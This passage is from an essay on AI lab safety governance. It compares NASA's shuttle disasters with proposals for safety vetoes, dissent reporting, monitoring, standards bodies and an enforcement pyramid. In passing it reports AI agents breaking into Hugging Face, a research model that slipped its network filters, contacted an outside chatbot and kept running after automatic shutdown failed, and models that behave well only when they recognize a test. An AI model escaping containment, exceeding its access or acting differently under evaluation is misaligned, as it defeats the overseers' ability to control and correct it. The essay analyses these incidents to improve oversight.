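The board's main organizational recommendations correspond closely to Vaughan's causes:

| Cause | Situation in January 2003 | What the board recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure of cost and schedule | Shrinking budget, fixed date for the space station | A flight schedule that matches the available resources |
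| Structural secrecy | Safety staff who relied on the shuttle programme for money | A headquarters safety office with its own funding and direct authority over the programme's safety staff |
| Shared belief that damage was acceptable | A programme that could waive its own technical requirements | A separate engineering authority that controls the requirements and every waiver, and has no responsibility for cost or schedule |

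Defenders of organizational reform can fairly say that NASA never tried the strong version before 2003. People can defend almost any failed remedy this way, so NASA's conduct after 2003 matters. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank, but it missed the shuttle. NASA grounded the fleet for another year. It had kept flying after worse incidents, so at least for a while it was treating a near miss as a warning.

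The following June, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch because of the remaining foam hazard. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them and publicly explained why. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely. A serious objection had reached the top in writing, which had not happened in 1986, but Griffin, who could override it, was also responsible for finishing the station on time. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but by the formula used earlier for safe flights, the risk could still have been as high as 12.7% per flight.

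### Authority, evidence and reporting at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues propose that an AI developer's safety staff be able to delay or halt a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fell short of this because it let the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Griffin's decision shows why an independent veto is difficult to establish. A chief executive is in charge of both safety and sales, so the veto is independent only if it belongs to a board committee or someone outside the company.

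An official who has a veto and gets blamed for every accident but never for delay will hold back models that ought to be released, including ones that are safer than those already in use. Barkett and colleagues do not discuss this problem. A partial remedy would be to make the official publish reasons for each refusal, as the company would have to for each release.

Their proposal on dissent would take fewer resources. A developer would have to record every formal safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release the model. At OpenAI, the two employees who warned executives about monitoring were told that the tests had to move quickly. Under this rule, someone with no stake in the launch date would have read both the warning and the reply. They also recommend a *pre-mortem*, in which staff meet before a release, imagine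 that it has ended in disaster and work out which decisions led to that outcome.

Barkett and colleagues want a model to advance to each stage of release only if there is positive evidence that it is safe. This is sensible, but NASA already had such a rule. Its readiness reviews required contractors to show that the shuttle was fit to fly, and for years Thiokol did so with calculations and tests. The burden of proof reversed only on the night before the Challenger launch, after the standard of proof had been falling for years. To keep the standard from falling, a developer would have to set it before seeing the results and give control of it to people who don't run the release.

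With a fixed standard, testers can also calculate how much evidence a claim needs. To be 95% confident that an agent takes a destructive action in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, they need 2,995 tasks in a row without a destructive action. If the agent fails once, they need about 4,700 tasks in total to support the same claim. Running that many tasks is feasible when the failure is a small mistake in a simulated office. For a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, and a model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them.

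AI companies could base no-fault reporting on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their own mistakes since 1976. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes names before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI version could collect reports of near misses from several companies, which might reveal patterns that no single company has enough reports to detect.

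Barkett and colleagues also propose outside evaluators who take no money from the developer and don't need its cooperation to get access, and an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air crashes and publishes its findings. They argue by analogy from three disasters and don't measure how well these proposals work. Still, the proposals would make it harder for a release to depend on one group's mistaken belief.

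### What OpenAI changed

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI adopted some of this voluntarily. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring is a significant expense because it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

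At OpenAI, the most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams together. This directly addresses what went wrong in June and July, when different teams had different parts of the information. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

Responders could still come to treat the new system's alerts as normal. If only one serious alert in 200 is real, about 61% of responders who have each handled 100 will never have seen a real one, and they will have had plenty of practice at explaining alerts away. OpenAI could counter this by planting realistic test alerts and measuring how often responders pause.

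A real test came on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept working for roughly two and a half hours more until staff ended the run by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the responders took about five times as long as the rule allows. OpenAI had become much better since May at noticing an escape, but had improved less at ending one.

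OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the resulting system of separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

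OpenAI also accepts the principle of positive evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It would like these documents to become full *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, but for now calls that an aspiration. A safety case can go wrong in the way Thiokol's charts did if its writers and approvers already agree on the conclusion.

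OpenAI's procedure for disclosing incidents resembles no-fault reporting in some respects. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, and says it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters. The earliest of the six incidents dated back to the previous October.

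Those deadlines don't help if nobody flags a case. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the warning about monitoring had already reached executives, and that did not help. The staff also know that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after the Hugging Face investigation. Whatever the true reason for the firings, an employee who believes the researchers' version will hesitate to raise concerns.

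The pauses temporarily relieved deadline pressure. Vaughan's remedy would require a more lasting change, such as a rule that OpenAI cannot schedule more releases than its safety staff have time to examine.

### A standards body run by the companies

No single developer can do much about competition, which is the best argument for acting together. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Talks began before Amodei publicly called that month for coordinated testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The body's reported name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies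 had at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

The model for an industry standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires nearly all firms that sell securities to the public to belong. A government agency also supervises FINRA. A voluntary club of AI developers would have neither mandatory membership nor government supervision, and a member could leave as soon as a rule became expensive. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea, so Meta, an important rival, might never join.

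If membership were compulsory, the body could make every developer wait for the same test, which OpenAI's reforms cannot do. Each developer could then wait without losing ground to the others. The body's examiners would also see incidents at several companies. But most people with the expertise for the job have worked at the companies they would examine, and could easily share the view of what counts as normal there.

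The most recent plan goes less far. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Barkett and colleagues want the money for auditors to come from elsewhere, because an auditor hired by a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. OpenAI itself asks for more than the plan requires in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it urges governments to enact safety and security requirements and support independent assessments.

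### When the remedy meets the other cause

Kagan and Scholz gave the inspector a different role under each of their three theories. The inspector acts as a policeman towards amoral calculators and as a consultant towards incompetent companies. The inspector acts as a politician towards companies that object on principle, which means explaining the rule, listening and sometimes changing it. They argued from their interviews that an agency that commits to one role will do badly with every company it misjudges. Amoral calculators gain time if the inspector acts as a consultant. Well-meaning managers become resentful if the inspector acts as a policeman, and they then contest each citation and do only what the letter of the law requires.

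None of these roles quite fits normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers knew more about O-rings than any consultant could have told them, and they didn't object to the rules. They needed a colleague or inspector who looked at the same damage, reached a different conclusion and had enough standing to influence the decision.

Much of the current oversight of AI is cooperative. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under California's SB 53, developers are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims. This suits a field where the companies have most of the expertise. But a calculating developer could write a framework that it will always satisfy, choose tests it expects to pass, and publish so many minor flaws that a serious one attracts little notice. Under a no-fault scheme, it could also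 avoid punishment for a known flaw by reporting it just before releasing the model. Aviation excludes deliberate violations from such schemes to prevent this, but someone then has to prove that the violation was deliberate.

Self-regulation in finance has failed in this way. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not uncover the enormous fraud he was running from the same firm. He had been prominent in the industry's own regulatory bodies and knew what examiners looked for.

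Punishing people who meant no harm can do as much damage. Vaughan cites Grabosky's 1995 review of studies in which a punitive approach reduced compliance. The effect on reporting could be worse than the effect on conduct. Suppose a developer's staff have 100 near misses a year and report 60, and the company fixes the cause of every one reported. That leaves 40 unfixed. If the threat of dismissal cuts near misses to 80 but staff report only a quarter of them, 60 go unfixed. Reports fall from 60 to 20, so the managers who introduced the threat will think it has worked.

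Staff who expect an investigation also stop writing down their doubts. Investigators would then lose the private messages that could best show whether the company knowingly took a risk for gain or gradually came to see the flaws as acceptable.

### Responsive regulation

A regulator seldom knows the cause when it has to act. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes an enforcement pyramid for that situation. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator uses persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

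The regulator can decide how to proceed based on how the company responds. Managers who had overlooked a danger will probably fix it once someone points it out. Those who object to the rule will say so, and may have good reasons. Amoral calculators will stall until a penalty makes stalling unprofitable. The regulator doesn't need to read anyone's private messages, and it uses its harshest measures only on companies that ignored milder ones.

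The theory builds on Scholz's model of enforcement as a repeated game. In an invented example, a developer can save 8 million dollars once by evading a safety rule while the regulator trusts it. The regulator then turns strict for good, which costs the developer an extra 10 million in every later round. If the chance that the game continues after each round is q, the expected later cost is 10q/(1 − q) million, and evasion is profitable only if q is below about 44%. A steelworks or a nursing home expects to face its inspector for decades, but a developer that believes the race for superintelligence will be over in two years may expect almost no later rounds. That developer could exploit the regulator's trust at the cooperative bottom of the pyramid with little expected penalty.

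Research by Braithwaite and Toni Makkai on Australian nursing homes gives the approach some support. Homes tended to improve after visits from inspectors who expressed disapproval but treated the staff with respect, and to get worse after visits from those who stigmatized the staff. This finding may not apply to AI developers, because nursing homes are numerous, visible and slow to change, and an inspector can tell fairly easily whether a resident has bedsores.

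Critics such as the British legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue that climbing the pyramid step by step makes little sense where a single failure could be catastrophic, and that companies often respond more to competitors or their own culture than to the regulator. Gradual escalation is also slow when some breaches go undetected. If a regulator detects half of all breaches and suspends releases only at the third one it detects, a developer will have broken the rule six times, on average, by the time its releases are suspended.

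The threat of the harshest penalties, at the top of the pyramid, also has to be believable. American regulators have no licence to revoke from an AI developer, and SB 53's maximum fine is so small for companies of this size that it is more like a warning letter. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, which is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, but it would have to be willing to take a popular product away from millions of people.

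Regulators who are friendly with the companies they oversee can also end up serving those companies' interests. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations. For AI, that could mean letting an outside evaluator such as METR see the incident reports and object publicly to a lenient decision.

This would only partly solve the problem of normalization, because the pyramid sorts companies by their willingness to cooperate. NASA cooperated after Challenger. It redesigned the joint, set up the safety office and complied with much of what the commission asked. A regulator following the pyramid would have had every reason to stay at the bottom while foam kept hitting the shuttle. An AI developer that sincerely regards a flaw as acceptable will also answer letters promptly and invite inspectors in.

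A regulator that cannot tell drift from calculation should look at both how the company behaves and whether the flaw is shrinking. Braithwaite argues that regulators should normally start with persuasion, but that serious danger can override this presumption. That approach could suit a flaw that a developer can reverse within days, such as sycophancy introduced by an update. But before a developer lets agents move money or reach critical systems, the regulator could require it to meet a limit on failures, with people outside the company setting the limit and measuring the failures.
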